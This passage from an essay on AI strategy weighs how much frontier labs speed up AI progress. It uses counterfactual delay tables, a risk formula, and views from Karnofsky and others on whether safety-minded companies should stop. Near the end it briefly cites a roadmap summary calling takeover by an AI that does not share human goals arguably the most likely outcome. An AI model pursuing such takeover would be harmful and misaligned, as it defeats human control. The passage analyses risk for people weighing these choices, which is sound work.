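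The roadmap also considers a responsible leading company that stops improving its models altogether and lets others overtake it. The company could put all its resources into safety, offer the results to whoever takes the lead, and show governments that it is seriously worried. The roadmap expresses doubt that a chief executive would agree to this. It also acknowledges that rivals might not use the safety methods, but warns that this objection could be self-serving.

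### When every developer calls its own effect small

Developers can together speed up AI progress substantially even if removing any one of them would barely change the timing. Suppose two companies are about to reach the same capability two weeks apart, and a third would need another six months. Without the first company, the capability would arrive two weeks later, and without the second, the date would not change. Without both, it would arrive more than six months later.

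One participant in an online discussion of whether Anthropic should stop claimed that the field would need another five to ten years if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped. The participant argued that the other companies are mostly following the leaders or working on approaches that won't succeed. As an example, they said that o1 persuaded other companies to commit large resources to reasoning models. Another participant thought that small groups mattered even more, and doubted that anyone else would have had the idea for GPT a month later if Alec Radford, who led the early work on it at OpenAI, had not pursued it.

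If this is right, each company's effect depends heavily on what the other two do. The example below uses six years for the joint effect and invented figures for the smaller delays.

| Companies that stop | Total delay | Added by the last one to stop |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2 months | 2 months |
| Two | 10 months | 8 months |
| Three | 72 months | 62 months |

A company that assumes the other two will continue can count its effect as two months. A company deciding after the other two have stopped should count 62 months. If all three share the total delay of 72 months equally, each is responsible for 24. The right number depends on the decision, so a company thinking of leaving on its own should use two months, while an agreement among all three should be judged by the full 72.

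Five years is much longer than the four to ten months by which o1 may have brought reasoning models forward. Even at ten months each, the three companies together would have to account for six such advances to save the field five years, and those advances would have to persist fully and not overlap. Moonshot's best model was also only about three months behind the leaders in December 2026. This short gap doesn't refute the claim, because Moonshot may rely heavily on the leaders' discoveries, but Moonshot would not have to start again from 2023 if the leaders stopped. The delay could still reach several years if the shutdown also frightened investors and slowed the growth of chip supply.

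The claim of five to ten years and Karnofsky's prediction of only a slight slowdown could both be correct, because they concern different scenarios. The first assumes that all three leading companies stop. Karnofsky's assumes that everyone who shares his concerns leaves the AI companies, which would still leave many capable people in place. He accepts that people should sometimes act as they would want everyone like them to act, as with littering. But he rejects this reasoning in the case of AI because he sees almost no correlation between his choice and the choices of people who don't fear the technology.

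That is a good answer to someone who thinks that if one company withdrew, all the others would follow. It is a weaker defence of several safety-minded developers or research groups, whose decisions are probably correlated because they read the same arguments and hire from the same circles. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky, suggested that around 2019 to 2021 the few leading companies were all run by people worried about the risks, so one company's restraint might have encouraged the others to hold back. Karnofsky thought this was partly right, but expected only a moderate slowdown even if everyone had held back.

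### Effects that remain if the gain washes out

A developer can change how dangerous the arrival of advanced AI is without changing its date. If R is the risk that it adds in such ways and S is the risk that it removes, its whole effect is

total effect on risk = m · [v_now − (1 − φ) · v_late] + R − S

Pressure on rivals to cut corners belongs in R. Even a company with no interest in catastrophic risk has ordinary reasons to delay a release, such as bugs and security holes, but a serious competitor makes it more tempting to release anyway. If that pressure raises the probability of catastrophe by 0.3 points, it does as much harm as permanently losing three months at the present value of 0.1 points each. That harm would be the same even if the frontier reached every later milestone on its original date.

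An extra developer may also make other companies and governments more determined to race. If a developer says it wants to automate AI research to gain a lasting advantage, a rival government may decide that falling behind is too dangerous. The two sides then have less reason to share safety findings or accept inspections. This can also lower v_late, because extra time is less useful when nobody trusts anyone else to slow down.

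Karnofsky gives three ways a safety-minded frontier company can reduce risk. It can develop cheap safety measures that others are willing to adopt, attract talent by being responsible so that rivals have to compete on safety, and tell the world what powerful models can do and how they behave. But each of these benefits needs the same counterfactual test as an advance in capability. If another company would have introduced the same safety measure six months later, the developer should take credit for only those six months. The net effect can also be hard to judge, as with RLHF, which spread widely both as a way to make models behave better and as a way to make them more useful.

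Christiano estimated that for safety researchers whose work happens to improve capabilities, the harm from acceleration was about 1% of the value of their safety work. That figure doesn't apply to a frontier developer, which improves capabilities on purpose and spends much of its money doing so, and it needs a much larger S to offset its acceleration.

The largest contribution to S could come from having a careful company in the lead when AI becomes dangerous. Suppose it uses three months of its lead for safety work worth 0.2 points a month. That removes 0.6 points of risk, enough to offset the risk added by a fully persistent six-month acceleration in the earlier example. The calculation assumes that no rival builds something equally dangerous during those three months and that the company actually stops. It might not, because each new training run might look only slightly riskier than the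 last, and a less careful rival will usually be close enough to justify one more. Even a leader that followed the roadmap would be taking a large risk. According to the summary, a takeover by AI that doesn't share human goals is arguably the most likely outcome of the plan.

A developer can try to extend its lead without accelerating the field. If it keeps its methods secret, rivals can't build on them, so it may stay ahead for longer while adding less to the field's progress. It would then have more months to spend on safety near the end, with less time lost to faster progress. However, secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the developer is as careful as it claims. Rivals will also learn much of what is possible from any product that earns enough to keep a company at the frontier.
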